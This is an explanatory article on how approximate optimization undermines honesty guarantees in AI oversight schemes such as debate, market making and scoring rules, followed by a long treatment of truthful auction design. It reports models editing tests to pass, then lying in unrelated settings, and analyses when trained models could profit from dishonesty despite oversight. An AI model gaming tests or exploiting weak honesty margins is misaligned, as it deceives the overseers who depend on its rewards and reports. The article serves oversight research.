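# When approximate optimization breaks the honesty guarantees of AI oversight schemes

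## What is an incentive guarantee, and where does approximation enter?

An incentive guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, honest behaviour gets at least as much reward as any alternative. Economists have long sought such proofs for auctions and other markets. AI developers want them for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, a judge or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model tends to learn whatever the score favours, including things nobody meant to favour. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that even slightly misconfigured programming exercises have led models to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of these models went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

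Scoring is hard when no program can check the answer and the work is too long or too difficult for people to judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which would take expert lawyers so much time to verify that even one score would cost too much. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing quantitative social science. It could compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one, and a judge who saw only the finished paper might well reward it. Both are examples of *scalable oversight*, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose output the judge cannot fully check.

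One response is to design the scoring rules so that honesty earns more reward than dishonesty, even though the judge checks very little. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments or rewards, and the study of such rules is called mechanism design. If the right mechanism exists, a model that becomes very good at earning reward under it should also be honest.

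*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives two readings of what it means for a model to have incentives. In the literal reading, a model's preferences are its training rewards, though modern training is so complicated that the resulting preferences are opaque. In the other, "preference" is shorthand for choices coherent enough that an observer can describe the model as if it were maximizing something. The paper notes that an auctioneer can raise revenue without a theory of how the human brain makes choices. Proofs about training need only the literal reading, because they are about which behaviour the reward favours.

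"Honest" also has a narrow sense. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define honesty as giving correct answers, so a careless mistake counts against a model just as a deliberate lie does. Honesty in this sense doesn't cover everything a developer cares about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

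### Three kinds of scheme

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models receive the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare the two places in full. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the paper treats as an empirical claim. The paper also proves that, under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that theorists believe extends far beyond what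 such a judge could check alone.

Market-based oversight is modeled on prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. In Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a human will finally believe about a question, and a second model chooses arguments to show the human that will move their belief as far from the prediction as possible. The two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The prediction serves as the market price, and once no further argument can move it, it should already reflect every argument. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the second model. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea beyond yes-or-no forecasts by valuing information by how much it improves a decision.

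Scoring rules apply where somebody eventually learns the right answer. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model state its confidence *q* as well, and subtracts a penalty of (*q* − 1)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.30 for stating 1.0 and 0.21 for stating 0.7, which is the lowest possible. This penalty, the Brier score, is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best score on average. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, adding this penalty cut the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy.

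### Equilibria in a small table

In debate and in markets, a model's reward depends on what another model does, so a guarantee needs a definition of what it means for each of them to play well. In an invented example game, an answerer tells the truth or lies, and a critic checks the answer or skips the check. Each cell gives the answerer's reward first and the critic's second.

| | Critic checks | Critic skips |
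|---|---|---|
| **Answerer tells the truth** | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.40 |
| **Answerer lies** | 0.99, 0.80 | 1.50, 0.20 |

A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other participants do. Checking is dominant for the critic, which earns more by checking in both rows. Telling the truth is not dominant for the answerer, because a lie earns 1.50 when the critic skips checking. It would be dominant if that payoff were below 1.00. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) calls a mechanism *truthful* when reporting one's true information is a dominant strategy for every participant. The textbook example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

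A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker condition, met by any set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. The top left cell is the only Nash equilibrium in this table.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits first, and a follower sees the commitment and gives its best response. If the answerer leads, it can expect a check either way, so it compares 1.00 with 0.99 and tells the truth. The Stackelberg and Nash equilibria agree here, but they can differ. Suppose that checking takes effort that lowers the critic's payoff by 0.20. Against a truthful answerer, the critic now prefers to skip (0.40 against 0.30), and once the critic skips, the answerer prefers to lie. No single cell is stable, and in the Nash equilibrium both sides randomize, with the answerer lying one time in five. But an answerer that had to commit to one row, with the critic seeing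 its choice, would still tell the truth, because the critic would respond to a lie by checking.

The choice of concept matters for training. A dominant strategy needs no assumption about how well the opponent plays. A Stackelberg guarantee for debate means only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues consider dominant strategies a much more stable and tractable target in practice.

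Each of these definitions has an approximate version. In an *approximate equilibrium*, no participant can gain more than a stated small amount by deviating. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses α for this amount and applies it to both the leader and the follower. If α is 0.02, the bottom left cell of the original table is an approximate equilibrium, because the critic is already doing the best it can and the answerer would gain only 0.01 by switching to the truth. The game therefore has an approximate equilibrium in which the answerer lies, even though its exact equilibrium is honest.

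### Four places where approximation enters

Proofs of honesty tend to assume that the mechanism and everyone involved compute perfectly. In real schemes, the mechanism's own computation, the judge, the participants' optimization and the search for an equilibrium are all imperfect, and each imperfection undermines the honesty guarantee in a different way.

Some mechanisms must themselves solve a hard problem before they can reward anyone. An auctioneer who sells many items in combinations often cannot compute the best allocation, and Nisan and Ronen proved that essentially any reasonable shortcut destroys the truthfulness of the standard payment rule. AI schemes take similar shortcuts. The market-making procedure should in principle run until the predictions settle, but in practice a developer will stop it after some number of rounds.

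The judge may give the wrong verdict. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as a tendency to accept claims that exploit human biases. They also distinguish the human judge's own mistakes from those of the model that a developer would usually train to imitate the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a plausible systematic error, in which raters prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing.

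Unlike other errors, judge error changes the rewards themselves. A participant that optimizes perfectly can then be dishonest because dishonesty earns a higher reward. This can happen even when the judge reasons well. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a buyer of information gives an event a probability of 0.1. A seller has a claim that would raise this to 0.4, and context that would bring it back down to 0.2. If the buyer pays for each piece of information according to how useful it looks on inspection, the claim earns more alone than with its context, so the seller withholds the context.

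Participants do not reach the best reward available to them, because training ends at some point and a model of a given size may be unable to represent the best strategy. The amount by which a participant's reward falls short of the best available is its *optimization error*. The same difficulty arises in *rational proofs*, in which a client pays a powerful service provider (the "prover") for the answer to a computation and sets the payment so that the correct answer earns the most. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) observe in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* that in many such protocols an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. With so little at stake, a prover may be lazy and return a default answer without computing anything, as *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) describes.

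Finding an equilibrium is also difficult because each model trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Irving and colleagues hoped that some form of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, would find approximate Nash equilibria in debate. They also described how it might fail. Agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest strategy that turns up by chance. Training can also settle in a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps either model but a very different strategy would earn much more. Reward stops rising at both local and global equilibria, so a plateau isn't enough to tell them apart. Buhl and colleagues' argument for the safety of a debate-trained agent requires an approximate *global* equilibrium, so they ask for separate evidence that the models have not left rewarding strategies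 unexplored.

### The honesty margin and the optimization error

A guarantee constrains an imperfectly trained model only when the honesty margin exceeds the optimization error. The *honesty margin* is the reward that a participant loses by being dishonest instead of honest, and the *optimization error* is how far the model's reward may fall short of the best possible. Suppose honesty earns 1.00 and the best lie earns 0.99, so the margin is 0.01. If training brings a model to within 0.02 of its best possible reward, the developer knows only that the model earns at least 0.98, so it may be telling the lie that earns 0.99. If training brings the model to within 0.005, it earns at least 0.995 and cannot be telling that lie every time.

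Under approximate optimization, an incentive guarantee only limits how often a model lies, because training maximizes the average reward over many questions. Let the margin *m* be the smallest reward lost by lying on any one question, and let *e* be the average optimization error. A model that lies on a fraction *f* of the questions loses at least *f* × *m* on average. This loss cannot exceed *e*, so *f* is at most *e*/*m*. With a margin of 0.10 and an error of 0.02, the model lies on at most one question in five. With a margin of 0.01 and an error of 0.005, it could lie on half of them. If the error is 0.02 and the margin 0.01, the bound is 200 per cent, so the model could lie on every question. Results on debate often have this form, and guarantee correct answers on all but a small fraction of questions.

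The literature on rational proofs calls the margin the *utility gap*. Chen and colleagues say that a protocol has a utility gap of *u* when a prover who gives the wrong answer loses at least 1/*u* out of a total budget of 1. This convention can mislead because a large *u* means a weak guarantee.

Larger rewards help against a temptation of fixed size, such as the computation that a lazy prover saves, but not against optimization error as such. With a budget of *B* the loss becomes *B*/*u*, and Bergemann and colleagues remark that rewards for AI agents, unlike wages, can cost nothing and have no upper limit. But if every reward in the example is multiplied by 100, the lie reduces the reward by 1.00 instead of 0.01, and the same trained model falls short of its best reward by as much as 2.00 instead of 0.02.

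A small margin is not evidence that a model lies. When the error exceeds the margin, the theorem no longer rules out dishonesty, but the reward is still slightly higher for telling the truth, and the model may be honest for other reasons, such as habits it acquired before this training began. In the example, a model that averages 0.99 may be telling the same high-scoring lie every time, or it may be telling the truth and occasionally losing points because it argues badly.

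## Why does an auction stop being truthful when its optimizer is approximate?

When a mechanism solves its own optimization problem only approximately, a participant may earn more by lying than by being honest. The honesty margin is then negative, and even a participant that optimizes perfectly will lie. Auctions are a good case to study because researchers have worked on this problem in auctions since the late 1990s and know fairly precisely which approximations keep an auction truthful.

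### The exact auction

A *combinatorial auction* sells several items at once and accepts bids on bundles. Bundles matter when items are worth more together than apart, like a left shoe and a right shoe. The auctioneer in this literature usually wants to maximize the total value of the items to the bidders who receive them, but only the bidders know their own values.

The standard way to learn those values is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, or VCG. Each bidder reports what every bundle is worth to it. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. It then charges each bidder for the loss that bidder causes the others, which is the total they would have had without that bidder minus the total they get now. With a single item, this is the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bidder's value because it deprives that bidder of the item.

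Suppose two items, a and b, are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for either item alone. Bidder 2 wants only a, which he values at 8, and bidder 3 wants only b, which she values at 7. The best allocation gives a to bidder 2 and b to bidder 3, for a total value of 15. Without bidder 2, the others could get at most 10, with both items going to bidder 1. With bidder 2 present, they get 7, so bidder 2 pays the difference of 3 and makes a profit of 5. Bidder 3 pays 2 (10 minus 8) and also makes a profit of 5. Bidder 1 gets nothing and pays nothing.

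A bidder's profit is its true value for what it gets, plus the others' reported values for what they get, minus the total value the others would have reported for their allocation if the bidder were absent. The bidder can't influence the last term, so it wants the allocation that maximizes the sum of the first two. The mechanism maximizes the same sum, but with the bidder's reported value in place of its true one. If the bidder reports truthfully, the two sums are identical and the mechanism chooses the allocation the bidder wants, so the bidder can't gain by lying. This holds whatever the others report, which makes truth a dominant strategy. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham include the proof "only to stress how easy it is" in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*.

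The proof holds only if the mechanism finds the true maximum, which often takes too much computation in large auctions. There are 10²⁰ ways to divide 20 items among 10 bidders, and VCG has to solve the problem again with each winner removed. Algorithms can avoid checking every allocation, but Lehmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√*k* of the best total for *k* items, which is a tenth for 100 items.

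### A greedy shortcut

An auctioneer who can't find the best allocation might settle for a good one and keep the same payment formula. The simplest greedy algorithm goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts every bid that doesn't conflict with one it has already accepted. In the example, it accepts bidder 1's bid of 10, which leaves nothing to sell, so the total is 10 instead of 15.

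The payments now give bidders 1 and 2 a reason to lie. Without bidder 1, the greedy algorithm would have served bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 15, but with bidder 1 present they get nothing. Bidder 1 therefore pays 15 for a bundle worth 10, and would have done better to bid 5 and lose. Bidder 2 gains by overbidding. If it bids 11 for item a, the algorithm accepts that bid first, rejects bidder 1 and gives item b to bidder 3. Bidder 2 then pays 3, as in the exact auction, and makes a profit of 5, whereas a truthful bid would have earned it nothing.

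Bidder 2 profits from lying because the lie corrects the algorithm's mistake. Nisan and Ronen prove that even with an approximate algorithm, a bidder's profit is the bidder's true value plus the others' reported values, minus a term the bidder can't control. A lie therefore increases the bidder's profit exactly when it leads the algorithm to an allocation where the sum of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values is higher. The table shows bidder 2's two options, first with bidder 3 as described and then with a bidder 3 who values b at only 1.

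| | Bidder 3 values b at 7 | Bidder 3 values b at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 2 bids 8 (the truth)** | total 10, profit 0 | total 10, profit 0 |
| **Bidder 2 bids 11** | total 15, profit 5 | total 9, profit −1 |

The greedy algorithm achieves a total of 10 without bidder 2, so bidder 2's profit in every cell is the total minus 10. In the second column, the lie makes the allocation worse, and bidder 2's profit falls by as much as the total does.

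The same formula limits how much a bidder can gain by lying. *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2002) shows that if the algorithm always finds at least 1/(1 + ε) of the best total *V*, no bidder can gain more than ε/(1 + ε) × *V* by lying. In the example ε is 0.5 and *V* is 15, so the limit is 5, exactly what bidder 2 gained. The incentive to lie therefore shrinks as the algorithm improves, but the limit is a share of the whole auction's value. In an auction worth 1,000, an algorithm that comes within 1 per cent of the best total still leaves room for a gain of about 10, which may be more than a small bidder's entire stake. Kothari and colleagues also note that they have not bounded how much such lies harm the allocation.

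That harm can be hard to predict. Nisan and Ronen give an example with one item and an algorithm that picks the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are truthful, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid slightly less than Bob, Bob would then like to bid less than Alice, and Carol may end up winning. Nobody has a dominant strategy, so each bidder's best bid depends on their guesses about the others.

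### Charging the lowest winning bid

An auction can use the greedy algorithm and still be truthful if it charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Bidder 1 wins as long as it bids more than 8, so it pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. Bidder 2 would have to bid more than 10 to win, and would then pay 10 for an item worth 8. Bidder 3 would pay 10 for an item worth 7. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy again, although the allocation still achieves only two thirds of the best total.

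This works because the threshold for winning depends only on the other bids, so each bidder in effect faces a fixed price. A truthful bidder buys the bundle exactly when it is worth more to them than that price. Overbidding can change the outcome only by making them buy at a loss, and underbidding only by making them miss a profitable purchase.

For such a threshold to exist, the algorithm must be *monotone*, meaning that a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more money or asks for fewer items. Lehmann and colleagues call the threshold the *critical value*. They prove that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy if the algorithm is monotone, each bidder gets its whole bundle or nothing, winners pay their critical values and losers pay nothing. Exact VCG also charges winners their critical values. In the exact auction, bidder 2 needed to bid only 3 to tie with bidder 1, and it paid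 3.

The proof covers only *single-minded* bidders, who want one particular bundle and attach no value to anything that doesn't contain it. This assumption is restrictive but plausible for some auctions. Lehmann and colleagues mention timber-rights auctions in New Zealand, where bidders typically wanted all the locations in one area.

None of these conditions concerns the quality of the allocation. Suppose that 100 items are for sale, one bidder offers 1.01 for all of them, and 100 others offer 1 each for a different single item. Ranking by highest bid sells everything to the first bidder for a total of 1.01, when 100 was possible. Lehmann and colleagues instead divide each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers, which puts the small bids first and achieves the full 100. With *k* items for sale, this ranking guarantees at least 1/√*k* of the best total, about as much as any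 fast algorithm can guarantee even if it ignores incentives. Both rankings are monotone, so both auctions are truthful with critical payments, despite the huge difference in quality.

The square-root ranking also finds the best allocation in the three-bidder example, since bidder 1's score of 10/√2, or about 7.07, is below bidder 2's score of 8. But the critical payments differ from VCG's. Bidder 2 pays about 7.07, and bidder 3 pays nothing because bidder 2's bid already blocks bidder 1.

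A more accurate algorithm can even be less truthful. In *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, Mu'alem and Nisan (2002) study bidders whose desired bundles the auctioneer already knows. They prove that if losers pay nothing, such an auction is truthful if and only if its algorithm is monotone and winners pay their critical values. They then consider the obvious improvement of running two monotone algorithms and keeping the better result.

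An invented example shows how combining two truthful algorithms can produce one that isn't truthful. One item is for sale. The first algorithm always sells it to Ann. The second sells it to Bob, who values it at 1, if Ann bids less than 12, and otherwise to Cara, who values it at 20. Both are monotone, meaning that nobody can lose the item by bidding more. Now suppose we run both and keep the result that gives the item to the bidder with the higher reported value. If Ann bids 11, she wins over Bob, but if she bids 13, she loses to Cara. Ann should therefore bid 11 when she values the item at 13, and no payment rule can change that without giving her a reason to lie when her value is 11. The combination is not truthful, even though both algorithms are and it never does worse than either on the reports it receives.

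Mu'alem and Nisan find a condition under which combining algorithms keeps the auction truthful. As a bidder raises its bid, the total that each algorithm achieves must never rise while the bidder is losing and never fall once the bidder wins. The second algorithm in the example violates this condition, because Ann's losing bid raises the total from 1 to 20. Greedy algorithms with monotone rankings satisfy it, so an auctioneer can run several of them and keep the best result.

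Critical payments fail when bidders value more than one bundle. Lehmann and colleagues use a two-bidder auction to prove that no payment rule can then make their greedy algorithm truthful. Red offers 10 for item a. Green values item b alone at between 0 and 10, and values the pair more. The algorithm ranks bids by average price per item, so Green gets both items if it bids more than 20 for the pair and otherwise gets only b.

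A truthful rule must charge Green one fixed price for the pair and another for b, whatever values Green reports. Otherwise Green could misreport its values to get the same bundle for less. Suppose Green values the pair at just over 20 and b at just under 10. If Green reports truthfully, it gets the pair, so the pair can cost at most about 10 more than b, or Green would rather have b. If Green instead values the pair at just under 20 and b at nothing, a truthful report gets it b. The pair must then cost at least about 20 more than b, or Green would rather have the pair. No two prices satisfy both conditions. They conflict because the algorithm chooses Green's bundle based only on its value for the pair, while Green's preference at fixed prices depends on how much more it values the pair than b.

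### Exact optimization over fewer outcomes

VCG payments are essentially the only general method researchers have for keeping an auction truthful when bidders have several wishes. Nisan and Ronen therefore ask which approximate algorithms an auctioneer can combine with these payments without losing truthfulness. One option is an algorithm that optimizes perfectly within a limited set of allocations fixed in advance. They call such an algorithm *maximal in its range*, where the range is the set of allocations it can produce.

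The simplest such auction sells all the items as a single bundle. In the three-bidder example, bidder 1 gets both items and pays 8, the most anyone else would pay for the pair. Bidder 2 can't profit by bidding 11, because it would then pay 10 for items worth 8 to it. Splitting the items would be better, but the split lies outside the range, so no bidder can bring it about by changing its report. The proof of truthfulness is the original VCG proof applied to a shorter list of outcomes.

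Nisan and Ronen's main theorem is the converse, that an algorithm with VCG payments can be truthful in a combinatorial auction only if it is maximal in its range, apart from ties and similar borderline cases. It is easy to show that no single bidder can raise the total under a truthful mechanism by changing its report, because every bidder profits from a higher total. But the algorithm might still miss an improvement that would appear only if several reports changed together.

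The proof rules this out by changing the reports one bidder at a time. Suppose the algorithm does not choose Y, the best allocation in its range, when all the reports are true. Because Y is in the range, the algorithm chooses it for some other set of reports. The proof starts from those reports and replaces each bidder's report in turn with the true one, modified to put an enormous value on that bidder's share of Y. A truthful mechanism must keep choosing Y after each replacement, or some bidder would gain by misreporting. The proof then removes the enormous values, again one bidder at a time. Y remains the best allocation in the range throughout, so the mechanism must still choose it. At the end, all the reports are true and the algorithm chooses Y, which contradicts the assumption.

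Nisan and Ronen call an auction *reasonable* if, whenever only one bidder has any use for an item, that bidder gets it. The theorem implies that no truthful VCG-based auction is reasonable unless it optimizes exactly. If it doesn't, some allocation must lie outside its range. When each bidder wants exactly its share of that allocation and nothing else, no one competes for any item, but the algorithm still can't satisfy everyone. Nisan and Ronen expect most natural methods, such as greedy choice and local search, to solve such easy cases correctly, which would make them untruthful with VCG payments.

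The result is harsher for many cost-minimization problems. One of Nisan and Ronen's examples is sending a film to many recipients over a network whose links have different owners. A truthful VCG-based mechanism for this problem must either always find the cheapest set of links or sometimes do arbitrarily badly. If it ever misses the cheapest set and the costs of all the links outside that set then rise, truthfulness forces the mechanism to keep missing it, however expensive the alternatives become.

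How much total value an auction loses by limiting its range depends on what is for sale. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2014) presents a mechanism for selling many identical items to *n* bidders. The mechanism splits the items into *n*² equal packages, plus one for the remainder, and finds the best way to hand out whole packages. It always achieves at least half the best total value. If bidders' values can take any form, no mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee more than half without asking the bidders exponentially many questions. If each bidder instead submits a list of quantities and prices, a finer range can get as close to the best total as the auctioneer likes, but the computation grows exponentially with the precision. Dobzinski and Nisan therefore see Nisan and Ronen's theorem as good news, because designers can use it to build truthful mechanisms.

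The loss is much larger when the items differ. In *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, Qiu and Weinberg (2024) describe the designer as choosing an "allocation bank", the set of allocations the auction will search. A richer bank contains better allocations but usually takes more communication to search. They prove that with *m* items, unrestricted values and a feasible amount of communication, the best bank guarantees only about (log *m*)/*m* of the highest possible total value, whereas algorithms that ignore incentives guarantee about 1/√*m*. No known deterministic truthful auction does substantially better than these banks, according to *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (2025).

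### The second-chance mechanism

Nisan and Ronen also propose a way to keep a good algorithm that isn't maximal in its range. Under VCG payments, a bidder's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better allocation, so their *second-chance mechanism* lets bidders help openly. Each bidder submits its values and an *appeal*, a program that takes everyone's reports and returns a different set of reports to try. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the output of each appeal, keeps the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports, and then applies VCG payments.

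In the greedy example, bidder 2 can report its true value of 8 and submit an appeal that replaces its bid with 11. The second run splits the items between bidders 2 and 3. This allocation is worth 15 by the original reports, so the mechanism keeps it, and bidder 2 makes the same profit of 5 as it would by lying. If bidder 3 values b at only 1, the second run's allocation is worth 9 and the mechanism discards it, so bidder 2 avoids the loss of 1 that lying would have caused. When everyone is truthful, the final allocation is at least as good as the one the algorithm would have found without appeals.

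Truth-telling is still not dominant in the usual sense, because the theorem about VCG payments applies to this mechanism too. The argument for honesty instead depends on what bidders know. Nisan and Ronen call an action *feasibly dominant* if the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would serve it better. They compare this to a match between two chess programs. Nobody can compute a perfect program, but Alice can submit one that is the best she knows of against every opponent she can think of.

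Nisan and Ronen prove that a bidder has a truthful, feasibly dominant action under two main assumptions. The time limit on appeals must be long enough for an appeal to test the lies the bidder has in mind, and the bidder must base those lies on the algorithm alone, without useful knowledge of the other bidders' appeals. With a longer time limit, the second assumption can be relaxed to let the bidder consider a limited family of appeals that others might make. A bidder who could predict the appeals well might still find a false report that made those appeals work better, and so have a reason to lie. Nisan and Ronen stress that the mechanism was untested and that its truthfulness needed experimental validation.

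Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, also rely on bidders' computational limits. They accept that profitable lies exist and require only that finding one be NP-hard. Nisan and Ronen object to this general approach because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so profitable lies may be easy to find in typical auctions.

Both defences look weaker for trained models than for human bidders. Reinforcement learning can reward a false report that a model produces by chance, even if the model doesn't understand why the report works. The second-chance argument would then require appeals that cover every profitable false report that arises in training, including reports that work only because of another participant's appeal.

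## Can any approximate algorithm be repaired to make honesty pay?

A general repair would turn any approximate algorithm into a truthful mechanism of about the same quality. Designers could then build the best algorithm they can and make it truthful afterwards. Such a conversion is called *black-box* if it only runs the algorithm on chosen inputs and observes the outputs. Several conversions come close to a general repair, but each needs extra knowledge about the problem or the participants, and most guarantee only a weaker kind of truthfulness. For some problems, no efficient conversion exists.

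### Rounding with a lottery

In *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, Lavi and Swamy first let the auctioneer split items into fractions. The best fractional allocation is the solution to a linear program, which computers can often solve exactly, so VCG payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. They then need to convert the fractional allocation into one with whole items while preserving the incentive to bid truthfully.

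Suppose an auctioneer sells items a, b and c. Bidder 1 values a and b together at 8, bidder 2 values b and c at 7, and bidder 3 values a and c at 6. Any two of these pairs overlap, so only one bidder can win and the best total is 8. If the auctioneer can award fractions of a pair, giving each bidder half of its pair raises the total to 10.5. Bidder 1's VCG payment is then 0.50, because the other two bidders get 6.5 when bidder 1 takes part and could get 7 without it.

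For these bundles, the fractional total is never more than 1.5 times the best whole total, whatever the bids. The mechanism therefore divides every share and every payment by 1.5 and treats the shares as probabilities. Each bidder wins its pair with probability 1/3. Bidder 1 pays 1 if it wins, so its average profit is 2.33. If it bid 20 instead, the linear program would give it the whole pair, so it would win with probability 2/3 but pay 7 when it won, for an average profit of 0.67.

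Each bidder's average value and average payment are exactly two thirds of what they would be in the fractional auction. Shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change which report is best, so the mechanism is *truthful in expectation*, meaning that honesty maximizes a bidder's average profit whatever the others bid.

In large auctions, the hard part is finding a suitable lottery. Lavi and Swamy construct one from any approximation algorithm that always finds a whole allocation worth at least 1/α of the best fractional one, and their mechanism achieves 1/α of the best total on average. The method applies to *packing* problems, where taking items away from a bidder never makes an allocation infeasible. For combinatorial auctions with *m* items, it guarantees about 1/√*m* of the best total even when bidders want several alternative bundles, the case where critical payments failed.

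Approximation can still weaken the honesty guarantee within this construction. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani, 2014) replaces the construction's slow exact computations with faster approximate ones. Approximating the lottery only reduces quality somewhat, because the mechanism can shrink all the shares slightly more and remain exactly truthful in expectation. But if the linear program itself is solved only approximately, the paper can guarantee only that honesty earns at least 1 − ε₀ of the best possible average profit. Even this guarantee requires a solution accurate to the order of ε₀⁵/*n*⁴ for *n* bidders. With ten bidders and ε₀ = 0.1, that is about one part in a billion, up to a constant factor.

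### Redrawing reports from a known distribution

In *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Hartline and Lucier (2009) repair algorithms without a linear program, but they assume that the designer knows the probability distribution of each bidder's value. Each bidder has a single private number, the value of being served. Payments can then make honest bidding optimal as long as raising a bid never lowers the bidder's chance of being served, averaged over the other bidders' values. Where an algorithm violates this condition, they group the affected bids into intervals. The mechanism replaces any bid in such an interval with a random draw from the known distribution within that interval, then runs the algorithm on the new bid.

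This repairs the combined algorithm from the earlier example, which sold the item to Ann if she bid 11 but to Cara, who values it at 20, if Ann bid 13. Suppose Ann's value is equally likely to be 11 or 13. Whichever she reports, the mechanism now runs the algorithm with her bid set to 11 or 13, with equal probability. She wins half the time either way, so she has no reason to lie. The average total value rises from 15.5 under truthful bids to 16, because Ann now wins less often when her value is 11 and more often when it is 13.

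The redrawn bid has the same distribution as a truthful one, so the other bidders compete against the same distribution of bids, and the designer can repair each bidder's incentives separately. But bidding truthfully is now optimal only on average over the other bidders' values, and only if they are truthful too. This property, called *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC), makes honesty a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

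The quality guarantee also holds only on average. When Ann's value is 13, the total falls from 20 to 16.5. Hartline and Lucier show that a conversion can destroy an algorithm's worst-case guarantee. In practice the designer must estimate from samples how the algorithm responds to each bid, which reduces the value slightly further.

### Replica-surrogate matching

Pooling relies on ranking bids from low to high, which is impossible when a bidder has separate values for many bundles. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian therefore replaced it with a small auction among simulated bidders. A bidder's *type* is all its private information, such as its full list of values. In the simplest version that Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017) describe in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, the designer does the following for each bidder:

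1. Draw *m* − 1 random types, called *replicas*, from the bidder's known distribution, and put the bidder's reported type among them in a random position.
2. Draw *m* more types, called *surrogates*, from the same distribution.
3. For each replica and surrogate, work out how much the replica would value, on average, the outcome that the algorithm gives to a bidder who reports the surrogate's type.
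4. Match every replica with a different surrogate so that the total value is as high as possible, and calculate VCG payments for this matching.
5. Run the original algorithm with the real bidder's matched surrogate in place of the bidder's report.

Suppose there is one replica besides the real bidder, and two surrogates. The bidder values the first surrogate's outcome at 6 and the second's at 5, while the replica values them at 4 and 1. The best matching gives the bidder the second surrogate and the replica the first, for a total value of 9. The bidder pays nothing, because its presence doesn't change what the replica gets. If the bidder lied to obtain the first surrogate, it would lower the replica's value by 3 and have to pay 3, so its profit would fall from 5 to 3.

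The method works because computers can solve matching problems exactly and quickly, so the VCG proof applies to the matching step. The original algorithm still handles the hard allocation problem. The matched surrogate has the same distribution as a truthful report, so again the repair doesn't affect the other bidders. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) used the mechanism as its main test case and checked the proof of truthfulness by computer.

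The loss in quality depends on how well the surrogates cover the possible types. With values between 0 and 1, a market of 1/(2ε^(Δ+1)) surrogates keeps the average loss per bidder to 2ε, where Δ is roughly the number of dimensions the types have. For a loss of 0.1, this formula gives 4,000 surrogates in two dimensions and about 10¹⁴ in ten.

### Exact incentives from noisy estimates

The values in step 3 are averages over the algorithm's possible outcomes, and a designer can usually only estimate them by running the algorithm many times. Dughmi and colleagues use an example with two urns to show why this matters. A participant values three objects at 1, 2 and 3. Urn A always yields the object worth 2. Urn B yields the object worth 1 slightly more often than the one worth 3, say 51 per cent of the time, so it is worth 1.98 on average. A mechanism meant to give the participant the better urn,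 which samples both and assigns the one with the better sample, will sometimes choose B by mistake. The participant can prevent this, and so gain on average, by falsely reporting that the third object is worth nothing to it.

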